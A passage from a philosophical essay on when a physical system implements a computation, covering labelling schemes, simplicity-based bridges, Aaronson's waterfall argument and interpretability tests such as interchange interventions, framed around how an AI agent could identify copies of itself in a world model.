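He calls the equivalent choice for computation a labelling scheme, a term he takes from Copeland. A scheme consists of one function that groups physical states into types and another that assigns a computational label to each type. Implementation is then a relation between a system, a model and a scheme. He is even willing to accept that every system implements every model relative to some scheme. But if we keep to one scheme, a prediction about which way a robot will turn can still fail, and we can still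 discover that a network of neurons computes OR when we expected AND.

He doubts that there is an informative general rule for choosing a scheme, but thinks particular projects provide good reasons to choose one over another. Engineers design modern digital circuits to have two stable states, one around 0 volts and the other around 2 or 3, so it makes sense to group the circuits' physical states around those two. Which state to call 1 is partly conventional, and some early electronic computers used the reverse of today's convention. When scientists study a brain, they choose groupings that fit its known structure and its owner's behaviour, and they prefer schemes that make accurate predictions in new situations. If several schemes remain, they can choose the most convenient.

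The result is a kind of pluralism about theories of implementation. Some theories group physical states by their causal roles and others by what they represent, and Curtis-Trudel sees no need to choose only one. Causal roles may be enough to explain why one chip needs more operations than another. But two machines with the same causal structure may compute different functions of numbers if their users have different numerals, and then we have to consider what the numerals represent.

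This works well for scientists because they bring a project with them, but agents can't always do the same. An AI's designers could give it the scheme they used for its hardware, in which about 3 volts means 1, but that scheme is useless in a cellular automaton, which has no voltages. Curtis-Trudel admits that a scheme suited to digital computers may not apply to brains, in which case brains would not compute relative to that scheme. He thinks it is enough to classify systems correctly within a given scientific context. Researchers who use different schemes might occasionally misunderstand each other, but they can usually clear this up by saying which schemes they mean.

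An agent has to compare both kinds of system in one calculation. Suppose that w₄ runs the agent on chips and w₅ runs it on neurons. If the agent applies only the scheme for chips, P(o | w₅) is 0 whatever o is, so it will rule out w₅ without any evidence against it. If it uses a separate scheme for each world, it has to choose both, and different choices can give different probabilities. Schemes can therefore conflict in a way that "fifty-two" and "one" don't when counting cards. Those two numbers answer different questions, but the agent uses every scheme to answer the same question, "which world am I in?", and two schemes may lead it to bet in opposite ways.

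### Doing without a privileged description

Schweizer thinks that no computational description of a system is privileged, and that whether it helps to see something as computing depends on our purposes and what we might learn. He does not think this rules out a computational account of beliefs and desires, though it may rule out one of consciousness.

Schweizer argues that Chalmers's conditions exclude too much. When you work through a Turing machine's steps with pencil and paper, drawing the tape each time, you make each new drawing because you understand the rules and choose to follow them, not because the previous drawing causes it. Yet this is a standard example of carrying out a computation. One could reply that you are part of the system, and that physical laws connect the drawings through your brain. Schweizer answers that nobody can actually describe people that way, and that we are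 the ones interpreting the drawings. But an agent with a complete world model could still make this reply, since its model would include your brain.

Schweizer also imagines someone who tosses a coin before each step and follows the rule only if it lands heads. If every toss is heads, he says, the person has carried out the procedure, though nobody could have relied on it. For a ten-step procedure, this would happen about once in a thousand attempts. Schweizer concludes that what matters is whether the right states occur in the right order. Bostrom's distinction suggests a narrower conclusion, because the person was following the rule at every step, and the coin is like a device that could have disabled a reliable core but didn't. Someone who scribbled at random and happened to draw the right symbols would be a better example for Schweizer, but it is much less clear that this person performed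 a computation.

Schweizer's point about pocket calculators is harder to answer. A calculator that accepts numbers of up to six digits can't add a million and a million, so it doesn't meet every conditional that addition requires. If we require only some of them, we have to say how many, and he sees no principled way to choose the number. He therefore distinguishes performing a computation on one occasion from instantiating a whole formalism, which physical devices do only to some degree.

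The agent can avoid part of this difficulty by describing itself as a finite machine, with a fixed amount of memory, and requiring a system to match that machine's whole table. Damaged copies would still match only part of it. If Schweizer is right that our purposes decide how much is enough, the agent needs a purpose that determines how much damage a copy can suffer before it stops being a copy. Its goals only determine which worlds are better.

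### Can the agent's design choose the labels?

Unlike a scientist studying an unfamiliar machine, an agent may know what algorithm it is looking for. If it does, it can try every way of labeling the machine and keep only those under which the machine runs that algorithm.

For the AND/OR circuit, this is enough. The circuit has three wires, and high can mean 1 or 0 on each, so there are eight labellings. AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the circuit's output is high only when both inputs are high, so the two match only if high means 1 on all three wires. If the algorithm requires an AND gate, that requirement determines the labels without any observer or convention.

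This doesn't work for every algorithm. If a gate's output is high when exactly one input is high, and the algorithm calls for a gate whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, four of the eight labellings fit. High can mean 1 on every wire, for instance, or it can mean 0 on both inputs and 1 on the output. Swapping EVEN and ODD throughout the parity automaton's table also leaves the table unchanged, so a dark lamp could represent either state. Specifying that the automaton starts in EVEN removes the ambiguity, as long as the agent knows when the lamp started.

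A whole agent could be symmetrical too. Suppose Cai's program treats cyan and magenta identically except for their names. Then any machine running Cai that has received CYYM can also count as a Cai that has received MYYC. Cai couldn't use its design to distinguish a world from one with those two colours swapped. It could still choose between Hypotheses A and B, because only one predicts that the eighteenth patch will be yellow, and swapping cyan with magenta never makes a patch yellow.

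Counting both labellings would double Cai's number of instantiations. But the symmetry comes from Cai's program, so the number would double in every world. The doubling would cancel out when Cai compared the worlds, so its probabilities wouldn't change.

The agent's design can therefore settle much, but not all, of what Searle leaves to observers and Curtis-Trudel leaves to scientific context. Putnam's rock also fits the design if we allow arbitrary groupings of states, so the agent first needs some other restriction on groupings. The design also has several levels, from source code down to circuits, and someone has to decide which level a copy must match.

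Another question is how freely labels may vary within one machine. If each wire can have its own convention, a machine with a thousand wires has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, or about 10³⁰¹. Under some of them, the machine might count as running the agent's algorithm even if nobody built it to. Specifying a typical labelling takes about a thousand bits, one for each wire, whereas "high means 1" covers the whole machine in three words.

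## Can simplicity pick out the right bridge?

An agent could reject any reading of a machine that takes too long to describe. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given object. Let K(W, b) be the length of the shortest program that prints both a world model W and a bridge b. The agent gives each pair a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K(W, b)), so that after observing o

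P(W, b | o) ∝ P(o | W, b) · 2^(−K(W, b)).

This applies Solomonoff's weighting to worlds with bridges instead of to bare sequences. Cai could then choose between its two hypotheses by comparing their total lengths. If A's laws and bridge together were 3 bits shorter than B's, Cai would consider A eight times as probable as B.

### The apricot

In Bensinger's apricot universe, a separate bridge links each atom of the apricot to some complex experience, and the bridges alone explain what the agent experiences. Very strict limits on bridges cause the opposite problem. If the only bridge allowed is that whatever exists is what the agent experiences, the agent has to conclude that the world is made of things structured like its own mental states.

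Counting the total length of the world model and bridge penalizes complexity in either. An apricot bridge that lists Cai's patches needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per patch. A world made of coloured patches needs the same list in its world model. Suppose the true laws and bridge take 500 bits and predict every patch. The list becomes longer than that after about 316 patches, and each later patch divides its probability relative to the true hypothesis by three.

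But the apricot hypothesis can use a shorter bridge. A bridge is a program, so it could simulate the tile world, read the patches off the simulation and ignore the apricot. If describing the apricot takes an extra 50 bits, the apricot with this bridge starts out about 10¹⁵ times less probable than the tile world. That ratio never changes, because the two hypotheses make the same predictions. This does no harm if Cai only wants to predict colours, but Cai would never get further evidence that it doesn't live in an apricot.

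### A short description of the rock

The same two methods apply to Putnam's rock. If the map lists a label for every interval, a thousand steps of the three-state traffic light take about 1,585 bits, and a million steps take a thousand times as many. A laptop's map doesn't grow this way, so simplicity rules out the rock after a long enough run.

The map doesn't have to be a list, however. An automaton without inputs follows a fixed course, so the map can contain the automaton's table and starting state, with three instructions:

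1. Read from the rock how many intervals n have passed since 12:00.
2. Run the automaton for n steps.
3. Return the state it reaches.

If the rock's own clock is hard to read, we can put a wristwatch inside the rock, as Sprevak suggested. The same instructions label every interval, however long the run. Their length is roughly K(M) + c, where M is the automaton and c is the length of the part that reads the clock.

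If M takes a million bits to describe, the K(M) penalty still heavily favors a laptop over a rock in the same world. But it may not help when the agent compares different worlds. A description of a world with the laptop usually has to include the laptop's program, so M adds to its length too. If the world contains only a rock, the bridge has to include M, but the description of the world is shorter because it leaves out the laptop.

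Short programs with long runs are a problem even within one world. Suppose M takes 200 bits and runs for a trillion steps. Picking out one laptop from everything else in the world might also take 200 bits, in which case length gives little reason to prefer the laptop.

The map does the computing here. To label the trillionth interval, it runs the automaton for a trillion steps, and the rock contributes only the number one trillion. Reading the laptop's state means looking at its memory, which takes no longer at the trillionth step than at the first. This suggests requiring the map to compute each label from the current physical state alone, in a time that doesn't grow in proportion to the number of steps completed. If the map could remember its previous answer, it could stay within that limit by advancing the automaton one step each time.

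The limit on running time has to be strict. If every doubling of the running time added one bit to the penalty, a trillion steps would add only about 40 bits. Some simple automata will pass even a strict limit. To label the traffic light, the map can compute the remainder when n is divided by 3, which is quick even when n is enormous. That seems acceptable, since a clock is a good controller for a traffic light.

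### Unpredictable inputs

The states an agent with a camera goes through depend on what the camera records. Suppose the agent has received a million bits that no shorter program can produce. If the rock is sealed in a box with no trace of those bits, the rock's map must list them all, whereas the real agent's map can read them from the camera. In a world that contains both, the rock's map therefore gets about 2^(−1,000,000) times the weight of the agent's. Cleverer programming can rarely shorten such a list by much, because fewer than one in 2^k strings of a given length have a description more than k bits shorter than themselves.

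A rock in the open is harder to exclude. The light that reaches the camera also reaches the rock, whose surface could act as one of Chalmers's input memories. The map can then run its own copy of the agent's program on the recorded inputs, so its description is short again, even if the inputs were unpredictable. But the map has to replay the agent's whole history to find its present state, so a limit on the map's running time excludes it.

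*A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) takes a more practical approach and considers whether we can make a system behave in different ways. We could build a programmable device from a rock's particles, but we would no longer be describing the result as a rock.

### Playing chess with a waterfall

The complaint that the map does all the computing can be stated more exactly in computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers a waterfall whose physics takes each of n initial states, s₁ to sₙ, to a different final state, t₁ to tₙ. For any rearrangement σ of the numbers 1 to n, we can label sᵢ as i and tᵢ as σ(i). Under these labels, the waterfall computes σ, which might represent a chess program.

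To use the waterfall to choose chess moves, you would need a reduction, here an efficient procedure that turns a chess position into an initial state of the water and turns the final state into a good move. Aaronson thinks that any such procedure would itself almost certainly solve the chess problem. He conjectures that for any chess program that uses the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't and that uses similar amounts of time and memory. If this is right, the waterfall has nothing to do with chess, regardless of who observes it.

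This depends on choosing reasonable encodings, since an encoding of the water's states could already contain the best moves. Aaronson replies that every computational problem assumes an encoding. For instance, factoring would be trivial if we wrote every number as a list of its prime factors.

Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty in identifying the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. They count a problem among the hardest if every other problem in P can be reduced to it under a restricted kind of reduction. The restriction is needed because a reduction allowed that much time could simply solve the other problem, so every problem in P would qualify. Theorists often limit the reduction's working memory to an amount proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which is a small multiple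 of 20 bits for an input of a million bits.

Aaronson draws the same lesson for waterfalls. He argues that anyone who claims a waterfall and a chess program are equivalent should have to show it using a kind of computation too weak to solve either problem. An agent could apply this condition to maps. But complexity classes concern problems that can grow without limit, and the agent is one machine of a fixed size. Chess on an ordinary board is also fixed in size, so the perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps needed for perfect play technically count as a constant. Aaronson replies, in a discussion of knowledge, that such absurd constants are rare in practice. The agent's designers would still have to choose an actual number of steps or bits.

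### Popcorn and integers

*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, a post by David Manheim on the discussion site LessWrong, applies complexity to these three examples. Manheim points out that a list of consecutive integers would serve as well as a rock. We can pair step N of any Turing machine with the number N, but somebody has to run the machine to find out what step N is. A map between two real computers, however, can be much simpler than the programs they run.

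Manheim also claims that a map for every Turing machine would require solving the halting problem. This doesn't affect Putnam's argument, which concerns finite runs. Anyone can write out a machine's first thousand steps without knowing whether it ever stops.

One commenter objected that the map does nothing to the popcorn and doesn't even have to exist, since a brain presumably computes without anyone having written down a map for it. This is a good objection to the idea that the computation happens wherever somebody builds the map. A time limit on computing the map avoids the objection, because how quickly a program could compute the map is a mathematical fact whether or not anyone runs the program.

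Another commenter thought that Manheim's criterion ruled out some interpretations but left it as hard as before to interpret computation objectively. Manheim conceded that "refuting" might be too strong, but said he doesn't need a definition of fire to point out something that isn't burning. That is a fair reply about popcorn, but an agent looking for itself also has to recognise the systems that do compute.

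### Millhouse's criterion

*A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation* (Millhouse, 2019) combines simplicity with conditions like Chalmers's. Millhouse treats an interpretation as a pair of functions. One maps physical states to the states of an abstract machine, and the other maps the machine's inputs to interventions on the physical system. For the bedside lamp, the second function maps the input 1 to a press of the button. If an input would put the machine in a certain state, the corresponding intervention must be one that would put the lamp in a physical state that maps to it. Among interpretations that pass this test, Millhouse prefers those with lower Kolmogorov complexity.

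*Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018) explains that an interpretation counts as long or short relative to the complexity of the machine. A map that contains a million-bit automaton is at least about a million bits long, so using the rock doesn't make the description any shorter. The comparison helps less with the parity automaton, whose own description is so short that even "dark means EVEN" is long relative to it.

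A commenter on Manheim's post suggested a similar measure for deciding whether a sandstorm emulates a person's brain for one second. Let x be a record of the brain's activity and y a record of the sand's. The measure is

K(x | y) / K(x),

where K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. A ratio near 1 means that knowing about the sand hardly helps. But a ratio near 0 is not enough for computation, because a video of the brain's activity would also make x easy to print. Millhouse's requirement about what would have happened excludes the video.

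Joslin objected in 2006 that virtual memory seems to be a counterexample to any simplicity criterion, because the true map has to follow data that keep moving. Millhouse replies that Joslin overstates the complexity, and that such cases may even favour simplicity. The map doesn't need to list every move, since the computer keeps a record of where the data are. Joslin also imagined a harmless computer worm that calculates digits of π, running for a few steps on one machine and then carrying its results to the next. Millhouse thinks his criterion would identify the calculation on each machine, but he knew of no work on what makes the whole run one continuous computation. That question would need an answer for any agent that moved between machines.

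### Weighting observers

UDASSA applies program length to observers directly. The name combines the universal distribution, which is Solomonoff's weighting, with the absolute self-selection assumption. You reason as if your present moment of experience were a random draw from all possible ones, where a moment is more likely if its program is shorter. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed the theory on a mailing list, and Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011.

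We can divide the program for an experience into two parts. The first simulates a world. The second, the phenomenological bridge, finds the observer in that world and translates its physical state into an experience. If one experience needs a program 20 bits longer than another's, it gets about a millionth of the weight. An observer found in a rock by using a complicated map therefore gets almost no weight.

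UDASSA also gives an answer to Bostrom's puzzle about splitting a computer in two. A computer two atoms thick gets about twice the weight of one that is one atom thick, because the program can locate the same experience in more places. The thicker computer already has about double the weight before insulation divides it, so the division doesn't have to cause a sudden jump from one experience to two.

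But weights also depend on how easy an observer is to find. An agent next to a unique landmark gets more weight than an identical agent in an ordinary place, although nothing inside them differs. Take One Button Per World, and suppose you are sure that the second agent counts as you. The two worlds have equally long descriptions, but locating the agent in world 1 takes d fewer bits. The expected value of pressing is then

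(2^d − 50)/(2^d + 1).

This is about −0.5 when d is 5 and 0.2 when d is 6, so one extra bit of directions is enough to change your decision.

Encryption can make an agent much harder to find. Some methods let a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. If an agent runs this way, a fast map from the machine to the agent has to include the key, and a 256-bit key divides the agent's weight by about 10⁷⁷. A map that tried every key would be shorter but would exceed any reasonable time limit.

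A defender of UDASSA can reply that some observers have to count for less than others. If a world contains infinitely many copies of you, you can't give them all the same positive probability, because the total would be infinite. Weighting by program length keeps the total finite. This explains why the weights must be unequal, but not why they should depend on landmarks.

### Which language?

Program length depends on the programming language. A commenter on Christiano's post, *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, objected that "description length" doesn't pick out a unique number. The standard reply is that changing the language changes every length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* mentions this result.

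If two bridges make different predictions about patch after patch, the evidence will eventually outweigh any constant advantage one of them started with. But the second agent in One Button Per World never sends you a signal, so you get no evidence that could outweigh it. A translator between languages can easily be longer than six bits, so the choice of language could determine whether you press the button.

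We could make the measure less sensitive to arbitrary choices. *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* proposes counting all the programs that print an object, not only the shortest. Two programs of the same length count as much as one program that is one bit shorter, and 256 count as much as one that is 8 bits shorter. For example, a program that draws a room has to put the zero point somewhere, but if any of eight corners would do, specifying one adds little to the measured complexity. We would still need to choose a language in which to write the programs.

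Pruss (2018) thinks the only promising way to restrict maps begins by specifying physical systems in "a truly fundamental language". A world model's own laws might supply such a language. In Cai's world, its basic terms would be tiles and shades. Using this language would stop anyone from making the rock's states look simple by inventing words for them. But an agent compares worlds with different laws, and their fundamental languages don't provide a common scale for description length.

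In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) argues more generally that any correlation between a description's simplicity and its success in new cases depends on interpretation. Simplicity is a property of the description's form, while success depends on what the description does. He accepts, though, that the two are correlated in practice. The commenter who gave the sandstorm example similarly worried that the measure works only if we first encode brains and sand in ways that suit human readers.

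### How much should a bad interpretation count?

Wherever we set a limit on a map's length or running time, a map just over the limit may be hardly worse than one just under it. Millhouse avoids this problem by treating implementation as a matter of degree. He considers adding a threshold but doesn't endorse one.

Brian Tomasik, whose views Manheim discusses, gives every interpretation some weight. He wants to know how much a physical system matters morally. For a system p, he adds up

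Σ w(i) · V(cᵢ),

where cᵢ is the computation that p performs under interpretation i, V is that computation's moral value, and the weights w(i) sum to 1. Simpler interpretations get more weight, and so do those under which the system would have responded correctly to other inputs.

Tomasik shows how simplicity can settle an interpretation that individual symbols leave open. Suppose a machine receives the rewards 0011, 0110 and 0111 for an action and keeps taking it. Later the action brings 1111, 1011 and 1000, and the machine then avoids it. If we read the rewards as ordinary binary numbers, the machine is avoiding the largest ones. But computers often use a leading 1 for negative numbers. Under that convention, the later rewards are −1, −5 and −8, and the machine's behaviour needs no further explanation.

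He also notices that weighting each interpretation by 2^(−K) has the awkward consequence of giving very simple computations far more weight than complicated ones. Any process implements an automaton that changes state once, since we can label everything before noon as one state and everything afterwards as the other.

An agent could use such weights to decide how strongly o supports each world, but small weights can add up. A penalty of 200 bits multiplies a false copy's weight by about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. If each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could serve as the clock for a false copy, the false copies together would outweigh a single real copy by more than 10¹⁹ to 1. With a penalty of 1,000 bits, their total weight would be negligible. Weights therefore avoid a sharp cut-off, but the agent's conclusions still depend on the size of the penalty.

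### A policy or a fact?

Simplicity can be a good policy even if it isn't what makes a bridge true. Aaronson describes a theorem by Leslie Valiant that helps to explain why. Suppose that a learner considers a finite set H of hypotheses, one of which is correct, and sees randomly chosen examples. After

m = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε. If each hypothesis has a description of 100 bits, H has at most 2¹⁰⁰ members. About 7,400 examples are then enough for 99% confidence of at most 1% error. The theorem doesn't assume that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. Short descriptions help because there are few of them, so a bad one is unlikely to fit the data by luck.

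This supports a preference for simple bridges when the agent can check their predictions against random examples. It doesn't help determine what counts as an instantiation, because nobody can give the agent a sample of correctly labeled physical systems.

Curtis-Trudel treats simplicity as one of several virtues of a labelling scheme. He compares choosing a scheme to fitting a curve, where we might accept a slightly worse fit for a simpler formula. Tomasik goes further and holds that only physics is real. On his view, algorithms are like tables. With enough ingenuity we could carve a table out of any large block of matter, but we reserve the word for things that are more naturally tables. He thinks there is no right answer about whether the traces of your algorithm in a wall are also you.

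He does give a practical reason to ignore them. A machine that reliably runs your algorithm will carry out the choice you make, but a wall that has matched it so far will almost certainly stop matching at the next step unless someone extends the map to fit. Jessica Taylor accepts that the universal prior isn't objective, but thinks it would be hard to prove that no principled map from physics to computation exists. Oesterheld could accept both points and still have his doubt.

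## Can a claim of implementation be tested?

Oesterheld saw no way to test whether a process implements an algorithm. Researchers who study artificial neural networks try to test such claims, because they can read and change every number inside a network while it runs. Their method works on any machine that can be inspected.

### Swapping a value between two runs

Suppose a machine adds three digits x, y and z, and we want to know whether it first computes s = x + y and then s + z. We can't tell from its answers, because a machine that starts with y + z gives the same ones. So we guess that a certain part of the machine holds s, and test the guess with an interchange intervention. We run the machine on one input, the source, and record the state of that part. Then we run it on another input, the base, and overwrite the part with the recorded state before the machine finishes.

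Let the base be 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 7, 9. If left alone, the machine answers 6 and 20. What it answers after the swap depends on what the part holds:

| What the part holds | What the base run then computes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 11 + 3 | 14 |
| y + z | 1 + 16 | 17 |
| x + z | 13 + 2 | 15 |
| x alone | 4 + 2 + 3 | 9 |
| the total | 20 | 20 |
| nothing the machine uses | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |

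One swap could agree with the algorithm by luck. Researchers therefore measure interchange intervention accuracy, the share of all pairs of base and source inputs for which the machine's answer matches the algorithm's. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, so a computer can check them all. For larger machines, researchers use a random sample of pairs. The test is less demanding than Chalmers's strong conditionals because it only puts a part into states that some input would have produced.

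*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* builds a definition of implementation on this idea. It describes both the machine L and the algorithm H as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules that determine some variables' values from others'. H is a causal abstraction of L if there is a map τ from states of L to states of H, and a map ω from interventions on L to interventions on H, such that

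τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that we allow. Run(Lᵢ) is the state L reaches after intervention i. In the adder, overwriting the part corresponds to setting s to 11, and both lead to 14.

In the simplest case, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of the machine's parts. Trained networks rarely work like this, because one neuron often contributes to several variables. For example, researchers trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, "same" or "different". They found no group of neurons that encoded whether the objects in one pair were the same, but they found this information after rotating the axes along which they measured the neurons' activity, so that each new axis combined several neurons in fixed proportions. The definition therefore lets us redescribe the machine's state before grouping its parts, so whether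 the machine implements an algorithm depends on the class C of redescriptions we permit.

The choice of C can change the verdict. Suppose another machine looks up the total T in a table with 1,000 entries and records S = x + y in a counter that nothing reads. We redescribe its state (S, T) as (S, T − S), which is (3, 3) in the base run and (11, 9) in the source run. Replacing the base run's first number with the source run's gives (11, 3), so T has to be 14, which matches the two-step algorithm. The machine passes this test for all million pairs, although it never uses S to find the total, because "changing S" under this description also changes T. The paper raises the same doubt about a circuit of logic gates that passes in a similar way.

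### If every redescription is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if C has no limits, any neural network implements any algorithm for the task it performs. They consider only interventions that use values from actual runs, as in the swaps above, and make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as sentences can.
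2. Different inputs always put each layer of the network into different states.
3. For every output, each layer has some state that leads to it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to follow the algorithm's steps in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Under these assumptions, a redescription can do the computing itself, as the map did for Putnam's rock. The second assumption ensures that every layer contains a complete record of the input, like one of Chalmers's input memories. The redescription can calculate x + y from this record and use the result as one of its coordinates. After a swap, it calculates what the algorithm would answer and selects a state of the layer that produces this answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

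Some of these assumptions can fail. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost certainly holds for newly initialised transformers, the type of network behind most language models, but only if the numbers inside them have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, though they think it holds in practice. The fifth restricts the theorem to algorithms with the same input-output behaviour as the network. Putnam's result for automata with inputs has the same limit.

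A redescription may exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They used language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each test sentence names two people, then has one give or say something to the other, and the model has to complete it with the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm stores the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer.

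Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. Yet with flexible redescriptions, the algorithm reached perfect interchange accuracy on models of every size with random parameters, even though these models couldn't do the task at all. With rotations alone, the largest model came close to perfect accuracy only after full training. On the task of comparing two pairs, the most flexible redescription scored over 80% on a small untrained network.

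The flexible redescriptions failed one test. Their accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that the redescriptions had not been trained on. This suggests a better test, in which a redescription has to work on kinds of input that nobody used to build it. The inputs have to be new enough, though, because the same redescriptions did well on new sentences with familiar names.

We could instead permit only rotations, but then we might miss real implementations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* mentions small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as a magnitude. No rotation or other linear redescription (one that only adds up fixed multiples of the neurons' activities) separates the two. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a redescription's complexity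 against its accuracy, and recommend deciding case by case.

### Values that the machine does not use

Limiting C to linear redescriptions doesn't exclude the look-up adder, since T − S is a linear combination of S and T. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report the same problem in trained language models in *Parasite Features* (2026). A parasite feature combines a direction that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that changes the output. They deliberately chose an absurd rule, in which the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the woman" takes "are". They still found a linear redescription that made one model appear to follow it.

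Their other example is a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that a model adding 27 and 64 might store the fact that it has to carry a one. If it does, swapping in the carry value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. In a model with eight billion parameters, rotations alone didn't produce this effect reliably, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two dimensions did. However, erasing those two dimensions only lowered the model's accuracy on sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, so carrying apparently depended little on them.

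Erasure also identifies the look-up adder, because it still adds correctly after we erase S, while a true two-step adder fails. But the method can also reject genuine implementations. If a computer runs every step on two processors, erasing s from one of them leaves the answer unchanged, even though both computed s. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that language models may compensate for erased parts in a similar way, so they treat the small drop in accuracy as strong evidence, not proof. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description of the model.

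### How many algorithms pass?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

First they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then listed every consistent way of reading a circuit's neurons as logic gates, which gave an average of 535.8 readings per circuit and 45,543 in all. Next they started from an algorithm and searched for groups of neurons that passed every interchange intervention. They tried only two algorithms this way, and both passed, with 159 different assignments of gates to neurons in total.

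The median number of such assignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four did not reduce it further.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a single true explanation of a network. An agent looking for itself can ask whether its own algorithm is among those that pass, and the results on that question are more encouraging. For another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas that all compute XOR, and only four passed. The test therefore rejected 52 algorithms that outputs alone could not have ruled out.

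Some of the remaining disagreement is only about labels. Two of the four successful formulas, "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", can use the same two neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged, as in the AND/OR circuit.

The location is less settled. In both formulas, either of two neurons could serve as the gate that detects whether at least one input is 1. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that the maps from a detailed causal model to a simpler one are not unique. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where the detailed model represents each variable. F has to return locations, so it would need a stricter kind of abstraction that assigns each variable its own group of parts. Even then, it would need a rule for when two successful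 assignments count as two copies of the agent.

### What an experiment cannot settle

An agent can run these tests inside any world model that includes laws, so it can test the second agent in One Button Per World even though it will never receive a signal from that agent. This answers part of Oesterheld's charge, because a claim of implementation makes predictions that can turn out false once we have fixed the algorithm, the interventions and the class C.

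But a swap can't test the choice of C. Suppose the second agent passes if we allow all linear redescriptions and fails if we allow only rotations. Repeating the experiment will confirm both results, and we still won't know whether to press the button. If a redescription fails when we try new kinds of input or erase parts, we have a reason to distrust it, but somebody has to decide how much the failure matters. Oesterheld's complaint is therefore much stronger against the criterion for implementation than against claims that apply an agreed criterion.

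### Tests for agents

An agent that can't say exactly which algorithm it is could look for agents in general. This might rule out worlds that contain only rocks, but it wouldn't locate the agent itself, since different algorithms can have the same goals. Researchers have proposed several criteria for identifying agents.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system's behaviour. We can describe the system as a device, with a table that gives an output for each input, or as an agent, with a function to optimise, from which we work out its outputs. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. The paper illustrates this with an object moving around a grid.

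As a simplified example, suppose the object crosses ten squares and could leave each in any of four directions. If it is a device and all device tables are equally likely, its path has a probability of 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million. If it is an agent with one of 100 equally likely goals, and exactly one of those goals predicts the whole path, the probability is 1 in 100. The path is therefore about 10,000 times more likely if the object is an agent. But if we initially put the odds of an agent at one in a million, we should still give it only about a 1% chance after seeing the path.

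The answer is therefore a subjective probability that depends on the prior. Someone must also specify which part of the world is the object and which events are its moves. Because the method uses only behaviour, it can't distinguish two programs that always behave identically.

Experiments could reveal more than a record of behaviour can. Kenton and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, start from the idea that an agent would act differently if its actions had different consequences. A mouse that has learned to turn left for cheese will learn to turn right if we move the cheese, but a ball that rolls left will keep rolling left.

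Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that produces a causal graph from the results of interventions. The graph includes ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, and mechanism variables, which represent the rules that govern the ordinary ones. A second algorithm converts the graph into a game diagram that identifies which variables are decisions and which are utilities, the quantities that the agents try to increase. Kenton and colleagues prove that these steps are correct under their assumptions.

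*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects to two of those assumptions. The method presupposes that some variables represent utilities, and its result depends on whether the modeller includes mechanism variables, so it can identify an agent in one model but not in another model of essentially the same situation. The paper proposes a measure of the degree of goal-directedness that doesn't need mechanism variables, but an agent would still have to choose the ordinary variables before using it on a bare world model.

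Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, give a criterion based on the system's internal state. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the true state of the world is hidden and only incomplete observations are available. An interpretation map assigns to each physical state of the system a set of beliefs about the hidden state, expressed as probabilities. The system counts as solving the problem if these beliefs change as Bayes' theorem requires and its actions are the best ones given these beliefs.

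The bedside lamp meets the requirement about beliefs. Suppose dark means certainty that the number of presses so far is even, and lit means certainty that it is odd. Each press should reverse the belief, and it does. The opposite reading also meets the requirement, even though the lamp then starts with a false belief and updates it correctly at every press, because the criterion requires consistent beliefs, not true ones.

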